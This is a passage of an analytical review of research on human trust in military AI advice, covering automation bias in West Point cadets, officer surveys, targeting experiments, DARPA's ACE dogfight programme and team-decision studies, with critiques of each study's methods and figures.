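The rate of automation bias depends on which trials are counted. The 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so participants could make the error in only about half the trials, roughly 258 for the cadets and 796 for the public. As a share of those trials, the cadets' 20 errors are about 8% and the public's 143 errors are about 18%.

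These figures are close to the 8.3% and 18.2% that Kahn and colleagues obtained from a regression on wrong-advice trials alone. The regression also adjusted for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Its 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. The higher pair of rates is more useful to a commander, who wants to know how often a person will follow the system when it is wrong. In both pairs, the cadets' rate is less than half the public's.

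### The measure of algorithm aversion

The figures for algorithm aversion appear to show that both groups rejected correct advice more than 40% of the time. The counts do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusions that people were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from accepting bad advice did not make them less likely to reject good advice.

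The paper's measure of "aversion" seems to count people who agreed with the AI from the start as averse to it. If about 258 of the cadets' trials came with correct advice, 229 cases of aversion would mean that they rejected it 89% of the time. The public's figure would be 90%. Yet the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly without help, so on most trials with correct advice their first answer probably matched the AI's and they had nothing to change. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the first answer, but its totals are too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of trials, one would expect about 519 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the paper reports 516.

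This also explains why the two groups have similar scores. Half of the advice was right, so people who seldom change their answers will score a little under 50% as a group, whatever they think of algorithms. Kahn and colleagues call the measure a "behavioral proxy" that cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

We can roughly correct for this by assuming that first answers were right as often in the test as in practice. On that assumption, about 59 of the cadets' 258 trials where the advice was right began with a wrong answer, and the cadets changed their answer in about 29 of these, or half. The public gave about 382 wrong first answers in such trials and changed about 78, or one in five. On these figures, the cadets were better than the public at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, like the discriminating officer in the earlier example.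 But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. Time pressure and obscured images may have made the cadets less accurate in the test, and if only 65% of their first answers were right, they took good advice about a third of the time. The true rate of algorithm aversion in this experiment is unknown for both groups.

### What the adviser's description changed

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. They hardly distinguished between the AI and the human analyst, at 6.5% and 6.1%. The public made little of either difference. They switched in 11.7% of trials for a well-tested adviser and 11.4% for the other, and in 12.1% for an AI and 11.1% for a human. (The paper's summary statistics put overall switching about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so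 the ratios are a better guide than the levels.)

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible, since a well-tested system ordinarily deserves more weight than an unfinished one. In this experiment, however, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the adviser described as well-tested was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about the system's quality. Their response does not show whether they would notice a system with a good reputation performing badly, which was the important question for a Patriot crew.

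The two groups differed less in their attitudes than in their behaviour. On an overall index of trust in AI, the cadets scored 0.61 and the public 0.59. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers. The groups differed most on whether AI is "sinister", which the public agreed with by a margin of 7 percentage points and the cadets disagreed with by 33. But the cadets were more sceptical that AI is more accurate than people, disagreeing by 7 points while the public agreed by 27.

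### The curve from nine countries

The task and the public sample both came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), for which Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who knew a little would be overconfident, as beginners often are (the Dunning-Kruger effect), and those who knew a lot would judge each case on its merits.

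Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on what the person had heard about AI, their experience with programming and AI applications, and a short quiz. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest score.

The curve has become a common way to picture automation bias, but it counts every change of answer after AI advice, including changes from wrong to right. The paper's appendix has a better sign of calibration. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of answer changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

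The right-hand end of the curve is also weaker than it looks. In the regression behind it, the log-odds of switching depend on background *b* through the expression

1.289*b* − 1.547*b*².

The 16% is the prediction for a person with *b* = 1, but the average score was 0.23 and nobody scored much above 0.86. At 0.86 the expression is close to zero, so the predicted chance of switching is a little over 19%, about the same as at *b* = 0. There is reasonable evidence for a hump, but only weak evidence that experts change their answers less than complete beginners do.

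The expression peaks at *b* = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The West Point cadets' average score was 0.41. Kahn and colleagues say that this places the cadets "further along the curve towards accurate calibration" than the public. That is true of the survey's unadjusted rates, which peak at a score of around 0.2, but on the fitted curve the average cadet is at the top, where people are most easily swayed. The later paper weights the score's components slightly differently, but the original weights would only move the cadets to about 0.39. Either the curve does not apply to cadets or something other than their background in AI kept their error rate low.

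### Military training as an explanation

The experiment compared two groups that differed in many ways, including a West Point education, and did not train anyone. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless reported it as evidence that training works. Kahn and colleagues are more careful, saying in their paper that they cannot prove the link. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' preparation was "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he also thought the result showed a way forward.

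The most obvious difficulty is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect the passage of time. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and by 2025 most students had probably seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. The task was indeed the same, but that does not show that people still understood "an AI algorithm" in the same way. The claim about the average person's knowledge is a guess, because the researchers did not survey the public again.

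Some of the study's own results count against any explanation based on AI, whether West Point's teaching or three years of chatbots. The cadets were also less easily swayed by the human analyst, and by about as much. In the regression, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, although a weak effect could go undetected in 870 trials. If learning about AI had protected the cadets, those who had learned the most should have made fewer errors.

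Skill at the task may explain more. The public got 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets got 77%. People who can see that a wing is tapered have a reason to ignore an adviser who disagrees. It is a little harsh to call it a bias when people who are guessing follow a supposedly well-tested adviser, because they have no such reason to ignore it.

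In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, people who got no practice images right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. At that rate, the cadets' better practice scores would account for only about two points of the nine-percentage-point gap between how often they and the public switched overall. That probably underestimates skill's effect, because when most people are guessing, a high score on five images is often luck and so a poor measure of skill. The same problem affects the regression's adjustment for practice scores.

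The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and 59% of them had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36%. West Point selects its students, and more than half of the cadets invited did not complete the survey. A stronger test would compare cadets with American civilian students in the same year, or test the same cadets before and after a course on AI.

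Even if training was responsible, the task was much easier than those on which real operators have made mistakes. Wrong answers had no consequences. Half of the advice was wrong, whereas an operator's system is usually right, so people stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Ten trials are too few to form a habit of not checking.

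The design also left out errors of omission, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer. The researchers counted only rounds in which participants could check the advice by eye, which excluded situations like that of the Patriot crews, who saw a classification on a screen but could not see the aircraft.

### Officers' stated trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied more senior people, but asked what they would trust instead of testing how they behaved. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the country's future generals and admirals. He reports in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that he received nearly 100 usable responses and that the sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

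Lushenko used a conjoint survey, a method from market research in which people rate several invented products. The researcher varies the products' features at random to estimate how much each one affects the ratings. Lushenko asked officers about a hypothetical new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. He varied nine features, including its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

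Civilian deaths affected trust most, with the highest level reducing it by 0.31 compared with the lowest, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between person and machine. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human involvement did not always raise trust. Trust did not clearly differ by whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or by whether China or Russia also had it. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is.

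These preferences are sensible, but they are weak evidence of how the same officers would treat a recommendation from the system. The survey gave them the system's precision and the number of people it would kill, whereas an officer deciding whether to accept a target has to estimate both. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions in the war room, but the scenario describes a technology in the field, and respondents made no decisions.

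A month later he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at civilian universities to become officers. These cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission. This fits poorly with the caution of the West Point cadets. The two studies measured different things in different people, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to generalise about how young officers treat AI.

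### Experiments on Israeli and Australian personnel

Israeli researchers have tested AI advice on a decision with more at stake, whether to approve a strike. The legal scholar Shereshevsky ran the study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, and describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the team built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and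 cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The Israeli team used "aversion" to mean trusting a machine less than a person, whereas at West Point it meant not following correct advice. Somebody can prefer human intelligence officers and still approve too many of the machine's targets. Closing this gap in trust does not necessarily improve decisions, because explanations that make people approve more AI-recommended strikes help only when the targets are the right ones.

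The Israeli result also differs from the West Point one, where cadets treated human and AI advisers almost alike. The difference may be due to the stakes, since identifying an aircraft in a survey harms nobody. Shereshevsky points to research suggesting that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether labels on a video image would change decisions to shoot. In August and September 2024, trainee officers in Australia watched a person come into view carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and had to fire only if the person showed hostile intent. The video had a correct label, an incorrect label or no label. The labels had no significant effect on the 54 trainees in the first round. The researchers suspected that the video was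 too clear for the trainees to need labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees, but the labels again had no significant effect. With so few people, and only a dozen decisions from each, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

One of the props was an unusually shaped camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate that, in the clear video, trainees who saw an incorrect label made the right decision 94% of the time when the person held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the person held the camera, which means they usually shot. A correct label made no measurable difference to the trainees' accuracy in those clips, although the camera was the object they most needed help with. They had been told to rely on a positive identification of hostile intent, and they seem to have trusted what they saw over the label.

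## Pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft

The cadets, officers and trainees in these experiments risked nothing if the advice was wrong. A pilot whose jet is flown by software depends on it for her life, so she is vulnerable in the full sense of Lee and See's definition of trust. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 to increase and measure trust under such conditions. Within about four years, ACE software was flying a real fighter in mock combat against a human pilot. The programme's published findings on trust are far more limited, and they do not establish whether pilots trusted the software too much, too little or about right.

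### From a simulated dogfight to a real one

A dogfight is combat between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. DARPA (2019) chose it as the test because new fighter pilots also start with dogfights, a "crucible where pilot performance and trust can be refined". Software that could handle the basics might earn trust in the same way.

ACE began with a competition in simulators, which *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes from the organisers' side. Eight teams wrote software agents to fly a simulated F-16. They practised against opponents built by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the best of which had learned by fighting earlier versions of themselves. In the final, in August 2020, the winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, fought a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course with the call sign Banger.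 The agent won all five fights, mostly with very accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first passed each other. Banger survived those early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring aggressively.

DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had "perfect state information", meaning they always knew exactly where the other aircraft was and what it was doing. A real fighter has to work this out from its sensors. DeMay and colleagues also suggest that such results can build people's confidence in automated partners. They may be right, but the trials did not measure anyone's confidence, and the wins are evidence only of how the agents perform in a simulator.

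DARPA had planned to move from simulation to small drones, then to a jet trainer and finally to an F-16. It skipped the drones because the Air Force Test Pilot School had the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights with AI agents in December 2022, some of them from its own programme. The ACE agents fought simulated opponents while a safety pilot was ready to take control. Ryan Hefron, who then ran ACE, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that there were no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

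In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft progressed from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Officials declined to give the win-loss record, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Hefron said asking who won missed the nuance of the testing.

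The safety pilots never used the switch in these fights, which is the closest thing to a public result on trust, but it is weak evidence. Kohler gives a total of 21 test flights for the project. If a fault that called for a takeover occurred on 13% of flights, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 21. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because some flights may not have included a dogfight and the team rewrote over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the project. The safety pilots were also there to watch the AI, whereas the future pilots DARPA envisions would be busy with other tasks.

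### Why DARPA wanted to measure trust

In ACE, the pilot decides on the overall strategy, targets and weapons in air combat, and the software does the manoeuvring. DARPA's *ACE* describes this as a move from operating one aircraft to commanding a mission in which the pilot directs several uncrewed aircraft.

This arrangement can fail even if the software flies well. A pilot who checks the software every few seconds will neglect the wider battle and gain little from the automation, while one who never checks may miss an error. The programme therefore set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because some pilots may already trust the software too much.

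Few other military programmes studied trust directly. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that defence research mostly focused on building trust into the machine by making it more reliable or explainable. They thought this necessary but insufficient, and called for more experiments under operational conditions.

ACE ran these experiments mainly in an old two-seat jet trainer, the L-29, at the University of Iowa. At first, a safety pilot in the front seat made the control inputs that the AI chose, according to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights*. While working on a battle-management task, the pilot under study could feel the aircraft make the turns and dives the AI had chosen. Sensors tracked the pilot's head and eyes. Dan Javorsek, the first manager of ACE, told The Next Web (2021) that this let researchers compare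 how much the pilot looked out of the window to check on the autonomy with the time spent on the task.

### What each instrument records

Researchers on ACE and related projects used four kinds of measure. Each is somewhat related to trust, but factors other than trust can produce the same reading.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
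| Questionnaire | The pilot's own rating of her trust | Her attitude, as she reports it | A wish to seem sensible, or hindsight about how the flight went |
| Eye and head tracking | How often she turns from her task to check the software | Where her attention goes | An absorbing task, a scanning habit or simple curiosity |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, sweating and similar signs | Arousal or mental workload | Physical strain, or a hard moment in the fight |
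| Takeovers | When she takes back control | Reliance | A safety rule, or a fault she did not notice |

The physiological signals are the hardest to interpret. If a pilot's heart rate rises as an opponent closes in, she may be worried about the software or about the opponent. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) investigates possible causes of workload when an AI is flying, including the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information in front of the pilot.

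A takeover is easier to interpret because it is an act that shows the pilot stopped relying on the software at that moment. But a count of takeovers does not show whether the pilot was right to step in. Suppose two pilots each watch the software fly 100 simulated fights, of which it would lose five if left alone. Both take over five times, one in the five fights the software would have lost and the other in five it would have won. Their takeover rates are identical, although the first pilot relied on the software perfectly and the second let every failure through. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what the software would have done without the takeover. They can find out by replaying the fight in a simulator, but they cannot replay a real flight.

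Questionnaires also cannot show whether a pilot's trust is warranted. A rating of four out of five could be too high or too low, depending on how good the system is. Adding more measures of the pilot does not solve this unless the system is measured too.

### What the researchers have published

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell et al., 2022) is the main live-flight study. Nine pilots each took part in nine short combat scenarios in the air, managing a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their own aircraft. The researchers derived possible real-time indicators of trust from the pilots' eye movements, mental workload, mission-task performance and disengagements of the autonomy, and checked these indicators against conventional questionnaires.

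The study contributes a way to measure trust in a manoeuvring jet, where pilots cannot stop to fill in a form. Highland and colleagues left for future work the task of sorting the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. The sensors' agreement with a questionnaire suggests that they pick up the pilot's attitude, but it does not help with this sorting because that attitude may be mistaken.

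In late January 2023 the Test Pilot School held what DARPA called a Trust Capstone, which used simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with "trust-calibration flights" in the X-62A later that year, but does not appear to have published results from either. The public record of the X-62A therefore covers how the software flew but contains almost nothing about how far pilots with other work to do would have trusted it.

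*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, that tried to change pilots' attention as well as measure it. Pilots did combat tasks in a manoeuvring aircraft, with and without a system meant to help them divide their attention. With the system, they performed better, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more. The better performance is encouraging, but the higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. The experiment also only simulated autonomous control, so it did not test how reliable the autonomy really was.

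### Comparing the pilot with the machine

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes an attempt by the software company SoarTech to bring the machine's reliability into the measurement. It uses definitions from the researchers Okamura and Yamada, based on three probabilities. *P*<sub>auto</sub> is the chance that the software succeeds at a task, *P*<sub>man</sub> is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and *P*<sub>trust</sub> is the pilot's own estimate of *P*<sub>auto</sub>. Then

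over-trust: *P*<sub>trust</sub> > *P*<sub>man</sub> > *P*<sub>auto</sub>

under-trust: *P*<sub>trust</sub> < *P*<sub>man</sub> < *P*<sub>auto</sub>.

Suppose a pilot would win 60% of a certain kind of fight and the software would win 75%. If she thinks the software wins only 50%, she under-trusts it and will take over when she shouldn't. If she thinks it wins 95%, she is wrong about the software but neither under-trusts nor over-trusts it under this definition, because leaving it in control is still the better choice. The definition is narrower than Lee and See's idea of trust that matches capability, and more practical, since it covers only the errors that would change who flies.

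The inequalities leave out the reason for handing over the flying. If a pilot can direct four other aircraft while the software flies hers, she might reasonably accept software that is slightly worse than she is, even though this would count as over-trust under the inequalities.

SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit to test cues for the pilot. One symbol showed whether the software rated the fight as going well, evenly or badly, and another warned of upcoming hard turns. A number gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the first symbol useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The win estimate was hard to compute, and it had to be reliable to be worth showing. This is the central difficulty with the approach, because pilots could wrongly trust a bad estimate of the software's reliability as well as the software itself. Taylor also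 points out that calibration sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the system less, which may be awkward for a programme set up to increase trust.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

The Air Force's main use for this work is the collaborative combat aircraft, a semi-autonomous drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Belfer Center (2025) describes such drones as wingmen for human pilots. Work with the Iowa L-29s has also moved toward this kind of teaming. In a test covered by The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission*, AI-enabled L-29s carried out an airborne controller's orders.

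The pilot no longer sits in the aircraft that the software flies, which affects both her trust and how it can be measured. She cannot feel a bad turn or grab the stick. Her reliance on the software shows in the orders she gives and the reports she accepts, so her situation is closer to that of the Patriot crews, who had to judge a classification on a screen.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied this situation in an F-16 simulator. Their employer, the training company CAE, funded the work. Fourteen military pilots and fourteen people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions against enemy air defences, with four drones under their command. In each mission, the drones combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each of five contacts, some real and some decoys. Participants were supposed to treat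 a contact as a target if its score was above 80%. The researchers made some scores misleading, but participants could check them against each drone's own data. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet, which blinked if they left it for 45 seconds.

Trust averaged 3.8 in the two missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.4 in the two with mostly bad ones. Participants also followed the recommendations more often in the better missions. Their trust therefore changed in the right direction with the machine's accuracy, which the live flights did not show. However, participants received feedback that a pilot in combat may not get, since she may wait a long time to learn whether she hit a radar or a decoy, or may never learn.

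Scielzo and Lin also conclude that a mission's first recommendations anchored participants' trust, which did not change significantly when the recommendations' accuracy changed partway through. This would be worrying for pilots whose drones work well until the enemy starts jamming them. But participants may have been responding to the majority of the recommendations, since three of the five were good in the mission that started well and three were bad in the one that started badly. The paper's text and its table of the design are also inconsistent about which recommendations were good in two of the missions, although the participants' scores fit the text better. Researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone uses the result to design a cockpit.

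The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands that recorded physiological data, and the experimenters' mistakes caused further data loss, leaving usable heart rates for the pilots only. Their heart rates differed slightly around the moments when they learned whether they had been right. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of a standard deviation, far too small to reveal one pilot's trust at a given moment. The researchers also pooled feedback that pilots were right with feedback that they were wrong, so they may have detected a reaction to feedback of any kind.

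### The Air Force's debate in 2026

By 2026 the question of trust had spread from fighter pilots to the rest of the Air Force, and from aircraft to AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. ACE shows why, since a pilot needs doctrine that defines which decisions are hers, training to learn where the software fails, and permissions that set what it may do without approval.

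Most of the concrete proposals concern training. Frank Kendall, who was Air Force secretary during the X-62A dogfights, argues that simulations and exercises are the key to trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). A RAND report proposes that the Air Force treat AI as a readiness issue and that personnel build their skills through a series of short certificates (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*).

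Some would go beyond teaming. Kendall's own advice that month was to "let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026). At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt, whose company Epirus sells counter-drone systems, said that crews must be able to trust their systems when they have only seconds to respond. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that he wants people to begin inside the decision loop and eventually end up outside it. Lack of time also led the Army to use Patriot's automatic mode, which contributed to the errors of 2003.

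Vice President JD Vance took the opposite view in May, warning graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). Better software would not resolve his objection, because it is about who should decide.

Javorsek had raised a more technical objection in 2022, after he left ACE to lead operational testing of the F-35. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) compared the Air Force with the makers of self-driving cars, who had spent some 20 years testing thousands of vehicles over hundreds of millions of miles, with people ready to intervene. The Air Force was trying to reach full autonomy with one X-62A and very few flight hours. Javorsek wanted to turn whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft and count the hours between disengagements. His proposal is a good reply to anyone who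 would rely mainly on simulators, especially since the X-62A did not behave quite as its simulations had predicted. But his measure shares a weakness with all takeover counts, because the hours between disengagements will rise if the software improves and also if pilots stop checking it.

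## Small teams that adapt to an AI teammate

Soldiers rarely decide alone, and a group usually judges better than its average member because different people make different mistakes. An AI adviser can remove this advantage. If eight operators see the same wrong label on their screens, many of them may make the same mistake, and a vote won't correct it.

### Votes weighted by confidence and brain signals

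In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, a study funded by a British defence laboratory, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested ways of protecting a group from a misleading adviser. Seventeen people, aged 24 on average, each wore a virtual-reality headset and a cap of electrodes and watched the ground from a simulated drone. When an object came into view, a frame around it showed the AI's opinion, red for a target and blue for a non-target. Participants had two and a half seconds to give their own answer, then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had been told the AI was not perfect. Each did three eight-minute blocks in daylight and three in dim light.

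For each person, the researchers trained a program on the brain activity recorded just after the frame appeared. The program produced its own classification of the object, with a confidence score. The researchers thought a person's brain might register what the object was even when the coloured frame led them to press the wrong button.

Baker and colleagues took separate answers about the same objects from participants who never worked together, and combined them into every possible group of two, four, six and eight, using several rules to reach a joint verdict. In this invented example, three operators look at a target that the AI has wrongly marked blue.

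| Operator | Answer | Confidence | Verdict from brain signals | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Non-target | 0.5 | Target | 0.6 |
| B | Non-target | 0.3 | Non-target | 0.2 |
| C | Target | 0.9 | Target | 0.4 |

A majority vote gives "non-target" by two to one. Weighting each answer by confidence gives 0.8 for "non-target" and 0.9 for "target", so C's answer wins. But if the blue frame raises A's confidence to 0.7, "non-target" wins by 1.0 to 0.9. The brain-signal rule gives 1.0 for "target" and 0.2 for "non-target", without using the answers or confidence ratings. A mixed rule gives the two kinds of evidence equal weight.

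The main results are for groups of eight in dim light.

| Rule | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Weighted by confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Weighted by brain signals | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Confidence and brain signals mixed | 63.2% | 93.3% |

The first column shows that a bad cue shared by the whole group can completely cancel the benefit of group voting. When the AI was wrong, individuals were right 43.5% of the time on average, and a vote among eight of them did no better.

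Baker and colleagues emphasise the 26-point advantage of brain signals over voting in these trials. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about 17% of the time. A commander would care more about the second column, which covers all trials, because nobody knows in advance which advice is wrong. In that column, brain signals alone were 0.3 points better than asking people how sure they were, and the mixed rule was about two points better. Both gains are small given that every operator would have to wear electrodes.

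Even these differences are uncertain. The 11.7 million simulated decisions that the paper cites as grounds for confidence all come from about 5,000 button presses by 17 people, and only about 440 of those presses were made in dim light with wrong advice. Two simulated eight-person groups share about four members on average. The paper also seems to describe running each person's program on all of that person's trials, including those it had learned from, which would make the program look more accurate than it is.

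Baker and colleagues concede that simulating the teams is the study's main limitation, but argue that remote operators often contribute to a decision without talking to each other. Most crews do talk, which could make their decisions better or worse. Operator C might persuade the others by explaining what she had seen, or A and B might talk her out of her view. On the *Vincennes*, crew members spread the wrong identification by talking to each other.

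### Fast and slow advice

A companion paper, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), examined whether the timing of advice matters. It also had 17 participants, apparently the same people, who did the same task in dim light with two different advisers. One coloured the frame at once and was right 78% of the time, while the other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

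| When the advice was wrong | Fast adviser | Slow adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 50.2% right | 61.1% right |
| Simulated group of eight, weighted by speed of answer | 74.2% right | 100% right |

Adding brain signals raised groups of eight with the fast adviser to 81.8%. It raised groups of four with the slow adviser from 85.9% to 92.8%.

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produces "blind compliance", while a delay lets people form their own view first. This fits the data-frame model, since instant advice is more likely to become an anchor. However, the advisers differed in both speed and accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The difference in accuracy may even have hidden part of the effect of speed, since people have more reason to follow an adviser that is right 90% of the time.

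There is also a simpler explanation for the perfect score. Participants could answer before the slow adviser gave its opinion, and those who did could not have been misled by it. A rule that favours quick answers gives these people the most weight. The score also depends on only about 15 objects, because the slow adviser was wrong on a tenth of roughly 150 trials.

### A model of co-learning

The participants in the drone studies had hundreds of trials to learn about the AI, but it learned nothing about them. In co-learning, both sides adapt. For example, an operator learns where the software fails, while the software learns which warnings she finds useful.

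In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) propose a four-part mathematical model of this process. First, the machine's authority increases or decreases as conditions change (adjustable autonomy). Second, giving it more authority brings more reviews and more demands for explanation (layered oversight). Third, explanations go in both directions, with the machine showing its reasons and uncertainty while the person labels data and points out constraints. Fourth, proposals for joint decisions include confidence levels and a rationale.

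The model tracks six quantities over time, including trust *T*, shared awareness of the situation *S* and the machine's authority *U*. Authority changes at the rate

*k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃*σ*,

where *σ* is the uncertainty of the environment and the three *k*s set how much each factor matters. In the model's worked case, trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. With the chosen weights, the rate is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18, so authority begins by rising.

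The case is an invented cyber attack on a coastal city's air-defence servers. The attack might also cut hospitals' data links. A planner and an AI have an hour to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For half an hour they learn from each other and the AI gains authority, but then trust collapses and the AI quickly loses that authority. The score for advantage against harm is positive for only 44% of the hour, so the planners would have to delay the attack, change it or call it off.

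Maathuis and Cools say these results show that the model is effective, partly because it withdraws authority under uncertainty, as doctrine would require. But they built that rule into the model, so this behaviour was to be expected. They also made military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, although disabling an air-defence network has the same military value whoever plans it. One printed equation seems to have the wrong sign, because it makes the planner's workload fall as the share of manual work rises, whereas in the text automation reduces the workload.

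A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions, including whether two safeguards work against each other. Under one of the model's rules, the machine loses authority when the person is overloaded. This would give the person more to do, so the rule also slows the arrival of new tasks. A planning staff could perhaps slow its incoming tasks, but a crew under attack could not. The simulation provides no evidence about how quickly real people learn or lose trust, because Maathuis and Cools chose those rates.

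Maathuis and Cools cite a Dutch experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), who added structured co-learning exercises to a search-and-rescue task with a robot. The exercises helped people understand the robot, but this understanding did not necessarily improve the teams' performance.

People's beliefs about a partner may be part of the reason. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams that had a supposed AI member, secretly controlled by a human expert. The all-human teams did better overall, though not significantly so on easy tasks, and gained more from experience. The supposed AI's presence seems to have made coordination harder despite the expert's skill.

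### DARPA's AI advisers to teams

The largest body of human data comes from DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams* (ASIST) programme, which ran several experiments in versions of the video game Minecraft. ASIST aimed to build AI that could infer its partners' goals and knowledge, predict what they would need and offer timely help. Psychologists call the human version of this ability theory of mind.

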